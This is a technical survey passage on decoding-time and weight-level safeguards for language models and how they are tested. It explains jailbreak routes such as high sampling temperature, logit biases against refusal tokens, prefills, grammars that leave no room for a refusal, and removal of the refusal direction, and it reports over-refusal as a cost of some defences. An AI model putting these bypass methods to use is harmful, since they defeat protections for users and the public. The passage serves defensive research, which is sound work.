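Constrained decoding forbids every token that would break a given format. A grammar usually defines the format. It is a set of rules for which strings are valid, such as the syntax of a programming language or of the data format JSON. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the basic loop. At each step, a program called a completion engine checks whether each token in the vocabulary would validly continue the text so far. The engine returns a mask with a 1 for each permitted token and a 0 for each forbidden one. The decoder sets the probability of the forbidden tokens to zero and samples from the rest.

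The remaining probabilities must again add up to 1, so the decoder rescales them. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the result for a permitted token v as:

q(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_{w in A} exp(z_w)

This is the ordinary softmax formula, except that the sum runs only over the set A of permitted tokens.

Suppose a shop's chatbot can return only one of four actions, each a single token, and a customer uses a jailbreak to ask for malicious code.

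| First token | Logit | Probability without mask | Probability with mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 5 | 92.5% | 0% |
| order_link | 2 | 4.6% | 61.0% |
| password_page | 1 | 1.7% | 22.5% |
| payment_page | 0 | 0.6% | 8.3% |
| human_agent | 0 | 0.6% | 8.3% |

The jailbreak has made "Sure" by far the most likely token, but the system cannot output it. No prompt can change that, because the mask depends only on the list of actions and the output so far. The customer will probably get a link to their last order, which is harmless but useless. A builder should therefore add an action for requests that fit none of the others.

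Most permitted values are longer than one token. Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Only What You've Signed up For*, give the example of two permitted names that a model writes as "Al" + "ice" and "B" + "ob". A mask that allowed these four pieces in any order would also allow "Alob". Their system stores the complete names in a prefix tree, so "Al" can only be followed by "ice".

Masking one token at a time can also change which permitted reply the system returns. Suppose the only permitted replies are "reset password" and "refer to staff". The model gives "reset" 60% and "refer" 40%. After "reset", it gives "password" only 1% and forbidden words the other 99%, while after "refer" it gives "to staff" 90%. The mask forces "password" after "reset", so the system returns "reset password" 60% of the time. But the model's probabilities for the complete replies are 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 and 0.4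 × 0.9 = 0.36. If the system chose in proportion to these, it would return "reset password" only 1.6% of the time. When the list is short, a builder can avoid the problem by computing the probability of every complete reply and comparing them.

*XGrammar* (2024) notes that finding the invalid tokens at every step directly slows generation. The method in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reduces this delay by doing much of the computation in advance. For complex programming languages, it computes the masks that exclude invalid tokens up to 700 times faster than earlier methods, and for JSON up to 30 times faster. The model then generates text almost as fast as it would without a grammar.

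### A valid form can still carry harmful content

If the engine works correctly, every completed output fits the grammar, but *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that the output may never be completed and its meaning may be wrong. An answer that reaches the length limit can stop halfway through a structure, so the receiving software should reject incomplete outputs.

Free text is a bigger gap. If the shop's chatbot returns an action and a message to the customer, the message can contain malicious code and still fit the format. *Decode-Time Grammars* measures how much freedom a mask leaves by summing the base-2 logarithm of the number of permitted tokens at each step. A choice among four actions leaves 2 bits. A message of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 adds about 1,660 bits. The measure does not account for how likely the model is to write anything harmful, but it shows that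 one open field removes nearly all of the restriction. The protection also depends on the operator writing the grammar, because a caller who supplies the format can use it to attack the model.

The safest design has no free text. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommend this design as a defense against prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into content that the model processes. In their "action-selector" pattern, the model only translates a request into one of several predefined actions, and the results of the action never go back to the model. However, the system can't help with requests its developers did not foresee.

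Permitted content can still mislead. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a chatbot that answers questions about medicines only by displaying passages from the official leaflet. A manipulative prompt could still make the model leave out the passage on when not to take the medicine. For a diagnosis chatbot, they suggest reducing the patient's description to a structured list of symptoms without open-ended text. This removes any hidden instructions, but the list could still include a false symptom.

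### Restricting what an agent can do

The same approach works for agents, which are models that act through tools such as email or a bank account. In Cardei and colleagues' system, a policy lists the tools and argument values permitted for each task. If a user asks the agent to share a report with Alice for viewing only, the decoder cannot write another recipient or grant editing rights. The policy is set from the user's instruction before the agent reads any outside content that might contain an attack.

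Cardei and colleagues use diffusion language models, which draft a whole passage and refine it over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The system applies the policy at every step, and a later part of a value can still affect an earlier one.

They tested it in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office environments, against an attacker program that had 100 attempts per scenario to revise its injected instructions. No attack succeeded when people had checked the policies. When language models wrote the policies without a human check, attacks succeeded in about 10% of the banking scenarios and in none of the other environments. The decoder enforces whatever list it receives, so a mistake in the list can let an attack through.

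The 0% result covers only attacks that need a forbidden action. Cardei and colleagues accept that an attacker could still influence which permitted action the agent takes, and sending Alice a misleading message might be permitted. Restricting the agent made it moderately less useful for banking tasks, but in the travel environment it completed considerably more tasks under attack than the unprotected agent.

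Some rules concern what an output does as well as its form. *AGDecode* (2026) checks safety conditions on program code during decoding. The time each check takes depends on which constructs could still follow, so a longer program is not necessarily slower to check. If a check takes too long, the system can accept the tokens provisionally and go back if a later check fails.

### Domain certification

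A medical chatbot that explains things in its own words must be able to produce free text, and no practical grammar can separate medical sentences from all others. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) instead proposes a statistical restriction called domain certification, which puts an upper limit on the probability that a system will give a particular forbidden answer, whatever the prompt.

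The VALID method uses two models. A general model, L, writes the answers. A much smaller guide model, G, trained only on material from the permitted domain, estimates how likely each answer is as text from that domain. G never receives the prompt, so an attacker can't use the prompt to manipulate G directly.

For a prompt x, L writes a complete answer y with N tokens. The system accepts the answer if:

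log₂(L(y | x) / G(y)) ≤ k · N

L(y | x) and G(y) are the probabilities that the two models assign to the whole answer y, and the operator chooses the limit k. If the answer fails, L generates another, up to T answers in total. If all T fail, the system declines to answer.

The limit has to grow with the length of the answer because the ratio does. Suppose L gives every token a probability of 0.1, while G gives 0.05 to tokens in a medical answer and 0.01 to tokens in an answer about tax fraud. The logarithm then grows by 1 per token for the medical answer and by 3.3 per token for the tax answer. The medical answer reaches 10 after ten tokens, and the tax answer reaches about the same value after three. A fixed limit therefore can't separate the two at every length, but a limit of 2 per token can.

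### Why the bound holds for every prompt

The derivation starts from the acceptance rule. Raising 2 to the power of both sides and multiplying by G(y) gives:

L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y)

Take any forbidden answer y and any prompt x. If y breaks this inequality, the system always rejects it, so the probability of returning it is zero. If y satisfies the inequality, L writes it with a probability of at most 2^(kN) · G(y) in each attempt. There are at most T attempts, and the probability that at least one of them produces y cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities. If M is the complete system, then:

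M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y)

The bound does not depend on the prompt, so no jailbreak can raise it. The table gives the bound for a 20-token answer with k = 6 and T = 1, which makes the first factor 2¹²⁰.

| Guide's typical probability per token | G(y) | Upper bound on M(y given x) |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻³ | 2⁻⁶⁰ | 2⁶⁰, no restriction |
| 2⁻⁶ | 2⁻¹²⁰ | 1, no restriction |
| 2⁻⁷ | 2⁻¹⁴⁰ | 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million |
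| 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻²⁰⁰ | 2⁻⁸⁰, about 8 × 10⁻²⁵ |

A probability cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 1 or more gives no information. The bound is useful only when the guide's typical probability per token is below 2⁻ᵏ, which here is 1 in 64. Each additional token then tightens the bound.

The system rejects a forbidden answer if a jailbreak makes L too likely to write it. Suppose a prompt makes L write the answer in the last row half the time. The ratio is then 2⁻¹ / 2⁻²⁰⁰ = 2¹⁹⁹, far above the limit of 2¹²⁰, so the system rejects the answer every time. Emde and colleagues explain that an attacker has to find a prompt that makes the forbidden answer unlikely enough to pass the test, and then hope that L writes it anyway.

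### The medical test

Emde and colleagues used Llama-3-8B as the general model. They trained a 184-million-parameter guide first on about 200,000 questions and answers from PubMedQA, a biomedical research dataset, and then on Llama's own answers to such questions. The forbidden answers came from a general question-answering dataset with its medical categories removed.

The certificate for the whole system is the highest bound for any forbidden answer in the test set. With one attempt per question, the system reached a certificate of 10⁻⁵ while wrongly rejecting 15% of medical answers. Allowing more attempts recovers some of those answers, and three attempts only triple the bound.

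On the PubMedQA benchmark, Llama scored 73.4% without restrictions, 66.7% with a certificate of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with one of 10⁻¹⁰. A question counted as correct only if Llama chose the right option and VALID accepted the correct written answer from the dataset. The scores therefore measure how many good answers VALID would accept, but not how good the system's own written answers would be.

A service with more traffic needs a stricter certificate. Emde and colleagues calculate that a service with 10 requests per second needs a bound of about 10⁻⁹ if it can tolerate one forbidden answer a year. With a bound of 10⁻⁵, a forbidden answer would appear about every three hours if every request came from an attacker who reached the bound. The certificate that reduces accuracy only slightly is therefore too weak for a busy service, which would need one that lowers the benchmark score by about a third.

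The certificate is set by the forbidden answer with the loosest bound, so most forbidden answers have much tighter bounds than it suggests. When k was set to reject 10% of medical answers, 95% of the forbidden answers had bounds below 10⁻¹⁰. The ratio is also a good detector if the operator doesn't need a strong certificate. A threshold of k = 5.35 rejected 99% of the forbidden answers and only 1% of the medical ones.

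### What the certificate does not cover

The certificate limits the probability of each forbidden answer separately, but an operator wants to know how likely the system is to give any forbidden answer at all. Adding up the bounds doesn't help, because there are too many possible texts. A 20-token answer with 20 interchangeable choices at each position has about 10²⁶ versions. Even if each had the bound of 8 × 10⁻²⁵ from the table, the total would be about 87, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1. Nobody can list all forbidden answers, so the certificate applies to a finite sample of them.

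Ignoring the prompt makes the guide hard to attack, but the guide then can't determine what an answer refers to. In Emde and colleagues' example of a tax chatbot, "Once a year" is a good answer to how often a tax report is due and bad advice on how often to shower, but the guide scores both the same. They suggest training the general model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer. That would help with honest misunderstandings, but probably not with an attacker who sets up a code in which ordinary medical words stand for something else.

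The guide also captures little of the meaning of the text it scores. It often can't distinguish a statement from its opposite, so a well-formed medical sentence containing a dangerous dose could pass. VALID keeps a system on its subject without ensuring that its answers are safe.

A general assistant has no narrow subject to stay on, so its guide would have to learn from text about chemistry, programming and everything else people ask about. The guide would then give fairly high probabilities to ordinary technical language, which also makes up most harmful instructions, so the bound would rarely restrict anything. VALID is therefore better suited to a specialised service. The service must also be able to wait for complete answers, because the system can't show any text before the test.

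### Guarantees that rely on trusted models

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, apply a similar idea at every token instead of to the complete answer. They want to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted books. A "safe" model has learned only from openly licensed text, while a stronger "risky" model may have memorised protected works. The system combines their probabilities for the next token:

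p(v) ∝ p_safe(v)^(1 − a) · p_risky(v)^a

The weight a lies between 0 and 1. At each step, the system makes it as large as it can while keeping the KL divergence between the combined probabilities and the safe model's within a budget. Any unused budget carries over to later tokens. With a budget of 0.1 per token, ten tokens on which the models agree would leave 1.1 for the eleventh. The system starts with a smaller budget if the prompt looks like a passage that the risky model has memorised.

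The divergences add up, so for every prompt the whole answer stays within the total budget K. In tests, the method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the risky and the safe model, with almost no loss of fluency or factual accuracy. With a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters and a risky one of 70 billion, generation took about 1.1 times as long.

The same guarantee would protect less against jailbreaks than it appears to. KL divergence is an average, so a rare answer can become much more common while adding little to the divergence. If the safe model gives harmful answers one time in a million and K is 1 (using natural logarithms), the combined system could still give them up to about 9.5% of the time. Unlike the guide in VALID, the safe model also reads the prompt, so it would itself have to resist the jailbreak or lack the harmful knowledge.

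An operator who doesn't know which model to trust can use several. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that at least s models in a group are safe, without knowing which. The system picks a model at random, lets it write an answer y and accepts the answer with the probability:

(average of the s lowest probabilities for y) / (average of all the probabilities for y)

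If every model gives y about the same probability, the system almost always accepts it. Suppose instead that one of three models has a backdoor and gives a harmful answer a probability of 0.9, while the other two give it a probability of one in a million. With s = 2, the system accepts that answer about 3 times in a million. If the system rejects R answers in a row, it returns no answer.

For every prompt, the probability of a harmful answer is at most R times the average for the s safest models. This bound holds without a definition of harm. But the system answers only where the safe models overlap, and even harmless language models can assign very different probabilities to the same long text. Kalai and colleagues also expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, because one jailbreak often works on many models at once. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure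 Generative AI* (2025), tries to identify the models that are unsafe for a particular task and excludes them from the decision.

### Guarantees that rely on a scorer

Other methods prove properties of the score that a safety model assigns to an answer, so the proof is useful only to the extent that the score accurately reflects safety. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) distinguishes proving a guarantee under stated assumptions from justifying reliance on it in an application. These methods need the most care in the second step.

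Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, give each answer a safety budget. A cost model scores the text as it is generated, the system subtracts each cost from the budget, and any continuation that exhausts the budget gets a very large penalty. They prove that the best possible method of choosing tokens under this rule is safe with a probability approaching 1. The working system can search only a limited number of continuations. It fell short of that probability with Alpaca-7B, where 91.04% of answers were safe, but reached 100% with Beaver-7B-v3.

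In *C-SafeGen*, Kang, Chen and Li (2026) check an answer one claim at a time. If a guard model flags a claim, the system goes back to the end of the previous claim and tries again. They then run the system on a set of calibration prompts to compute an upper bound on its risk. If the guard found no risk in 1,000 calibration answers, the bound at 95% confidence would be about 0.3%. The guard that steers the system also measures the risk, so harm that it can't recognise counts as safe. The bound also depends on future prompts resembling the calibration prompts, and an attacker will choose ones that don't.

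Bounds can also help before a system goes into use. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) calculate how likely a model's answer to one prompt is to pass an automatic check, for example for leaked private data. Their program explores the possible answers, starting with the most probable, and adds up the probability of those that pass and those that fail. If answers with a total probability of 70% have passed, 5% have failed and 25% remain unexplored, the true chance of passing must lie between 70% and 95%. Random sampling can easily miss rare failures and gives no such certainty. Wadhwa and colleagues also placed requests inside randomly drawn adversarial instructions. For all five open-weight models and all three kinds of harm they tested, they showed with 95% confidence that at least 42% of these instructions raised the risk of a failed check above their threshold.

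## Securing caller settings and models whose weights are public

Output-side safeguards rely on the defender controlling how the model generates text. A hosted service gives up part of that control when it lets callers, the programs that send requests through its API, choose settings for each request. A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up all of it.

### Sampling settings

Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 that changing only the sampling settings could jailbreak many open models of the time. One of these settings, the temperature T, divides every logit before the softmax step:

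p(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_w exp(z_w / T)

A temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more likely. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model opens with a refusal 99% of the time and with an agreement 1% of the time. At a temperature of 2, it opens with an agreement about 9% of the time. A caller who asks ten times then has a 62% chance of getting at least one agreement, compared with 10% at a temperature of 1.

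A provider can fix the settings, allow a narrow range, or test refusals at the extremes of the range it allows. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record that version 1.0 of its Python toolkit, released in August, dropped temperature, top-k and top-p from the methods for sending messages. Since October, requests that set them can also return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. Anthropic gives no reason in the notes, so safety may not have been the motive. Without these settings, callers lose a simple way to get more varied text, or more repeatable answers for testing.

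Changing the sampling settings can also weaken other protections. Anthropic warns that if a caller changes them, text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 might not carry the watermark that identifies it as AI-generated.

### Prefills and forced tool calls

A prefill can make a model continue an answer it would have refused to begin. A provider can reject prefills, accept only harmless ones such as an opening bracket, or check the answer as the model generates it, as Any-Depth Alignment does.

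Anthropic chose to reject prefills on newer models. In the blog post *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, the developer ProAndMax says the change came without a deprecation period and broke programs that began the answer with the first characters of a JSON record. Anthropic's migration guide recommended structured outputs, where the service enforces the format, or rewritten prompts. ProAndMax wrote a small program that replaces each prefill with an instruction to start the answer with the same text. This is safer than a prefill because the model can decline an instruction, but it may also follow the instruction imprecisely.

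Forcing a model to call a tool has a similar effect, as Zou and colleagues found when they tested circuit breakers. Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 now return an error if a caller tries to force a tool call. Callers can still require a tool's inputs to fit a format, but the model decides whether to use the tool. A program that expects a tool call every time has to handle replies in ordinary text too.

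A caller can also rewrite earlier parts of a conversation. When a caller sends back reasoning from one of Anthropic's newest models, the service checks that the preceding instructions, tools and messages are unchanged. Anthropic introduced this check to prevent illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs, and acknowledges that editing a conversation has legitimate uses. The check offers little protection against a false history because callers can choose to have the service drop the reasoning and accept the edited conversation.

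### Token biases and visible probabilities

A token bias adds a number to the logit of a chosen token, so a caller could use it to suppress refusals or a safeguard such as the reset token.

Limiting the size of the bias helps only if the limit is low. If a caller lowers the refusal token and raises the agreement token by the maximum amount, the model that refuses 99% of the time will agree about 7% of the time with a maximum of 1, and more than 99% of the time with a maximum of 5. A provider can also block biases on tokens that begin refusals or control a safeguard, though a list of refusal openings will never be complete. If the provider removes biases altogether, callers can no longer use them to ban a particular word, but those who use them to favour certain labels can use a fixed list of permitted answers instead.

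Some services also return the probabilities of likely tokens. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* cites an attack that trained a separate network to select unsafe tokens from a model's logits. An output classifier may not help, because the attacker can assemble the harmful text outside the service. The provider can withhold the probabilities or return them only for a short list of labels. Callers then lose a confidence measure they might use, for example, to send uncertain cases to a person.

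### Formats that leave no room for a refusal

When a caller requires an answer in a programming language, constrained decoding blocks a plain refusal such as "I can't help with that".

The grammar study tested ten models on requests for malicious code, using an ordinary Python grammar. The average attack success rate rose from 22.0% to 67.4% on five hosted models, including GPT-5 and MiniMax-M2.7, and from 54.9% to 81.8% on five models that the researchers ran themselves. A stricter measure, which counts only code that does what was requested, rose from 11.0% to 36.6% on the hosted models.

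OpenAI and Fireworks AI, which hosts open-weight models, both accept grammars from callers. Any screening they applied during the tests did not stop the attack. A provider could check a grammar by testing whether it permits any ordinary refusal. If R is a set of refusals and L(G) is the set of all texts that grammar G permits, the format leaves no room for one when:

R ∩ L(G) = ∅

The provider could add a refusal to the outputs the format permits, or let the model write a few tokens before applying the format and stop if it refuses. A classifier can also check the finished code. Accepting only formats written by the provider is stricter, but callers who use unusual programming languages or data formats would lose the guarantee that the output is valid.

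### Training a model to stay safe inside a format

The same researchers propose CodeShield, which trains the model to write harmless code when it can't refuse in words. The harmless code has to vary because an attacker can choose a grammar that excludes a particular response. GPT-5 often responded to the Python grammar with a statement that does nothing. When the researchers excluded that statement from the grammar, the attack success rate on one benchmark rose from 55.5% to 70.3%.

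CodeShield uses direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. For each pair, training minimises:

−log σ(s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)), where s(y) = β · log(p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x))

Here p is the model in training, p_ref is the original model, and β sets the strength of the preference. Before training, s is 0 for both answers and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.22.

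For each of 2,000 malicious requests, the researchers took a refusal, a harmful program and five unrelated harmless programs from a public collection. They then trained the model to prefer the refusal to the harmless programs, and the harmless programs to the harmful one.

Ordinary refusal training doesn't teach a model to prefer harmless code to harmful code. Suppose that after this training, the model responds to a harmful request with a refusal 99% of the time, harmful code 0.9% of the time and harmless code 0.1% of the time. If the caller then imposes a grammar that rules out refusals, the probability of harmful code rises to about 90%. Swapping the original probabilities of harmful and harmless code would reduce this to about 10%, and the model would still refuse 99% of the time when the grammar isn't imposed.

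The table gives average attack success rates over two benchmarks, first without the grammar and then with it.

| Model | No added training | Trained to prefer refusals | CodeShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 28.4%, 83.1% | 5.4%, 77.4% | 2.1%, 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.9%, 84.3% | 34.3%, 45.5% | 22.6%, 5.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.5%, 66.7% | 9.5%, 46.6% | 4.8%, 7.9% |

With CodeShield, Qwen2.5-7B is safer when the caller imposes the grammar than when the caller doesn't, so a provider still needs ordinary refusals to work well. CodeShield also changed the share of ordinary programming tasks solved on the first try, which fell from 53.7% to 46.9% on Llama-3-8B and by less than two points on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, but rose slightly on Qwen2.5-7B. These tasks did not include legitimate security work, where a model that mistakes a request for an attack might return unrelated code without explanation.

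In an adaptive attack, another language model revised the grammar over ten rounds to exclude the harmless code. Success rates stayed between 4.4% and 12.6%. However, the researchers scored only the last round, whereas a real attacker could keep the best result from all ten. They also used a language model as the judge, which agreed with people on 87 of 100 sampled answers.

### Making the refusal direction hard to find

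CodeShield changes the weights, so it stays in place when someone else runs the model, unlike classifiers, probes and decoding rules. Two methods from November 2026 are designed to make refusal behavior harder to remove from the weights.

INSEP protects against edits that remove the refusal direction. Attackers usually estimate this direction from the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Brugere and colleagues train the model so that this difference reveals very little. They project each prompt's activations onto the estimated direction, which gives one number p per prompt, and measure how well these numbers separate harmful prompts U from harmless prompts S:

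d = (mean_U(p) − mean_S(p))² / (var_U(p) + var_S(p))

d is 8 when the means are 3 and 1 and both variances are 0.25, but 0.005 when the means are 2.1 and 2.0 and both variances are 1. Shrinking all the activations wouldn't lower d, because the numerator and denominator of the fraction would shrink by the same factor.

At each of 150 training steps, the system draws 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and selects the 64 of each that are easiest to separate. It then recalculates the direction, as an attacker would, and adjusts a small set of added parameters to reduce d. The full loss is:

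4 · d/d₀ + 4 · R + 2 · C + 2 · P

d starts at d₀. R keeps the model's existing refusals, C keeps its answers to harmless prompts, and P trains it to refuse after an opening that agrees to help. The system draws these openings at random from 86 variants, including plain sentences, headings and numbered lists, and the tests use different openings.

On Llama-3.2-1B, the estimated direction originally distinguished harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. After training, it did no better than chance. Along another direction, a harmful prompt still scored above a harmless one 99.9% of the time, but removing that direction did not remove the refusals. A host could therefore probably still train a probe on a model protected by INSEP.

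Brugere and colleagues tested INSEP and six other defences on eight models, using four attacks that edit the weights and one that uses prefills. An automatic judge scored harm from 0 to 1. Averaged over all models and attacks, the score fell from 0.50 without a defence to 0.08 with INSEP. The most effective attack on every undefended model was an automated editing tool that users have applied to more than 5,000 published models. INSEP reduced the average harm score for this attack from 0.82 to 0.08.

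The table shows results for five of the models, before and after INSEP. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model | Average harm, five attacks | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.60 → 0.09 | 6.0% → 8.7% | 46.7% → 48.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.73 → 0.29 | 5.5% → 6.0% | 64.2% → 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.50 → 0.08 | 5.1% → 6.4% | 78.2% → 78.3% |
| Phi-4, 14B | 0.31 → 0.02 | 10.3% → 21.7% | 81.0% → 77.2% |
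| Qwen3-14B | 0.64 → 0.02 | 5.3% → 10.9% | 79.8% → 76.2% |

False refusals rose on all eight models, and the three largest each lost almost four points on MMLU. Some of the other defences reached lower harm scores by damaging the model. One lowered Llama-3.2-1B's harm score to 0.003, but the model then refused 87% of harmless prompts.

The main version of INSEP protects only the activations at the last token of the prompt. When attackers could also search the four preceding positions on Llama-3.2-1B, the worst harm score rose to 0.33, compared with 0.80 for the undefended model. Protecting all five positions reduced it to 0.13 but took 500 training steps instead of 150. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimises a new direction on the protected model rather than estimating one from averages. They also used only short prefills, which are much easier to resist than hundreds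 of tokens of harmful text.

### Spreading refusals across more of the network

An attacker can also disable refusals by switching off the neurons that contribute most to them. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) counters this by training the model to refuse without those neurons.

The method first compares the model's activations on pairs of nearly identical prompts, one harmful and one harmless. In each tested layer, it marks the 1% of neurons with the largest differences, switches them off, and repeats this for five rounds. Training then starts with the most important fifth of the marked neurons switched off, and the method switches off another fifth every 200 steps. Direct preference optimisation on 1,000 safety examples meanwhile trains the remaining neurons to produce refusals. After training, the method restores all the neurons.

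Switching off all the neurons at once worked less well than doing so gradually, because it removed most of the model's safe behaviour and some of its general ability before training began. On Gemma-2-2B, the average harm score after an attack on its safety neurons was 0.71 without the defence, 0.38 when training switched off all the neurons at once and 0.23 when it switched them off gradually. The same training with no neurons switched off gave a score of 0.52, so a large part of the improvement comes from switching off neurons and not just from the extra safety training.

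The table gives results before and after the defence. Results for the first two attacks are measured by the harm score, from 0 to 1, and results for the prompt attacks by the percentage of requests the model fulfilled.

| Model | Switching off safety neurons | Removing the refusal direction | Ten kinds of prompt attack | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 41.6% → 13.2% | 2% → 4% |
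| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48.3% → 17.8% | 5% → 1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53.1% → 33.0% | 4% → 4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 68.8% → 27.2% | 3% → 1% |

The defence improved resistance to prompt attacks even though its training included no jailbreak prompts. It also remained fairly effective when the attacker switched off three times as many neurons, with harm scores between 0.25 and 0.39. An attack that found the neurons in another way was more effective against two of the models, scoring 0.37 on Llama-3.2-3B and 0.44 on Qwen3-4B. On Llama-3-8B it scored only 0.03, compared with 0.79 against circuit breakers.

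General ability changed little. MMLU scores fell by 3.2 points on Llama-3.2-3B and by less than 2 points on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and scores on a test of truthfulness rose by 9 to 14 points on all four models. The false refusal rates are less certain because they come from only 100 XSTest prompts, and at least some of the models were trained on the benchmark's other 150 prompts. Training also needs enough memory for a second, frozen copy of the model.

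The results can't show which of the two methods is better, because the two groups used different harmful prompts and set up the attack differently. Removing the refusal direction from the undefended Gemma-2-2B gave a harm score of 0.12 in the INSEP tests and 0.80 in those by Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, a larger difference than most defences make.

### How long the protection lasts

Neither method offers much protection against further training. After Brugere and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on harmful examples for 100 steps, its harm score was 0.72 with INSEP and 0.73 without any defence. All seven defences they tested ended within 0.07 of the undefended model's score, and four scored worse. INSEP takes 150 steps to install, so removing it took less training than adding it. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude fine-tuning attacks from their threat model.

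The test covers only one small model, and larger models may behave differently. It also doesn't show how much protection remained after 10 or 50 steps. But its result agrees with Qi and colleagues' result for Llama-2. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards, as it did with Gemma's mid-answer refusals.

INSEP and Addition by Subtraction therefore mainly make quick edits harder. That could stop people who rely on ready-made tools and don't know how to fine-tune a model. But once one skilled person has removed the refusals and published the modified model, anyone can download it, so developers can't rely on either method to contain a seriously harmful ability after release.

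### What a hosting company can add back

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can restore safeguards that the published weights lack. It can assemble the conversation itself, reject prefills, restrict sampling settings, and add probes and classifiers. Brugere and colleagues also list rate limits, monitoring, and revocable access.

The host of a model with public weights has to set up these safeguards deliberately. Two widely used programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, have constrained decoding built in. In the grammar study, the Python grammar raised the attack success rate on one benchmark from 20.3% to 85.5% for MiniMax-M2.7, which Fireworks AI hosted. A host could run CodeShield's training on its copy of such a model and also have a classifier check the code before returning it. CodeShield's developers ruled out such checks partly because of the delay, which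 a small streaming classifier would largely avoid.

If customers can fine-tune the model, the host should keep its classifiers where customers can't change them and test each new version of the model. The host also needs to know who is sending requests. Anthropic now lets platforms that resell access to Claude identify each end customer, so that a restriction or ban can apply to one customer instead of the whole platform. Companies that host open-weight models could do the same.

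These measures protect only the host's service. A banned customer can download the same weights and run them elsewhere if they have the hardware and skill. Hardware is an obstacle for a very large model, but a model with a few billion parameters can run on an ordinary computer.

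## Testing whether the safeguard holds

People who propose a safeguard usually test it themselves, often with attacks that others designed for different systems. In a more convincing test, the tester first decides what kind of attacker to assume, which harmful goals to include and how to score the results. The tester then measures the model without the safeguard, runs fixed and adaptive attacks on the protected system, counts false refusals, and removes one layer at a time to see what each contributes.

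### The attacker and the harmful goals

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access: white-box access, prompts that return text with token probabilities, and prompts that return text alone. The tester should choose the level that real users will have, which is white-box access for public weights and usually text alone for a hosted service. The usual assumption in computer security is that the attacker knows how the safeguard works, whatever their level of access.

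Nasr and colleagues give their attackers a large computing budget because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break within 24 hours isn't secure. An operator may still care about difficulty, since a harder attack deters some people. In that case, the attacker's budget in queries, hours or dollars belongs next to the success rate.

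The harmful goals in a test need to stay harmful when an attacker rewords them. A request for a gun to attack a crowd becomes an ordinary question about buying a gun once the attacker leaves out the purpose. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the non-profit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) therefore used 180 technical requests for information with little or no legitimate use, and had two experts rate each one. They added 180 less technical requests that openly state a harmful purpose. The experts disagreed most about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous knowledge overlaps with industrial work. If a test contains many such borderline requests, some of its "jailbreaks" will be answers that a reasonable operator would allow.

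### Deciding what counts as a success

The oldest scoring method searches the answer for typical refusal phrases. This method favoured SafeDecoding in that safeguard's original test. It has become less reliable as developers train models to give a safe partial answer instead of refusing. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave gives the example of a model that answers a question about building explosives with a list of licensed pyrotechnicians and a safety lecture.

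The table applies three scoring methods to four invented answers to a request for weapon instructions.

| Answer | Search for refusal phrases | Model that judges helpfulness | Rubric plus relevance check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that", then full instructions | Attack failed | Attack succeeded | Attack succeeded |
| "Sure", then only safety advice | Attack succeeded | Attack failed | Attack failed |
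| "Sure", then a vague overview | Attack succeeded | Depends on the judge | Attack failed |
| "Sure", then detailed help with a different crime | Attack succeeded | Attack succeeded | Attack failed |

The phrase search gives an attack success rate of 75%, and the rubric gives 25%. The only answer the rubric counts as a success is the one the phrase search misses.

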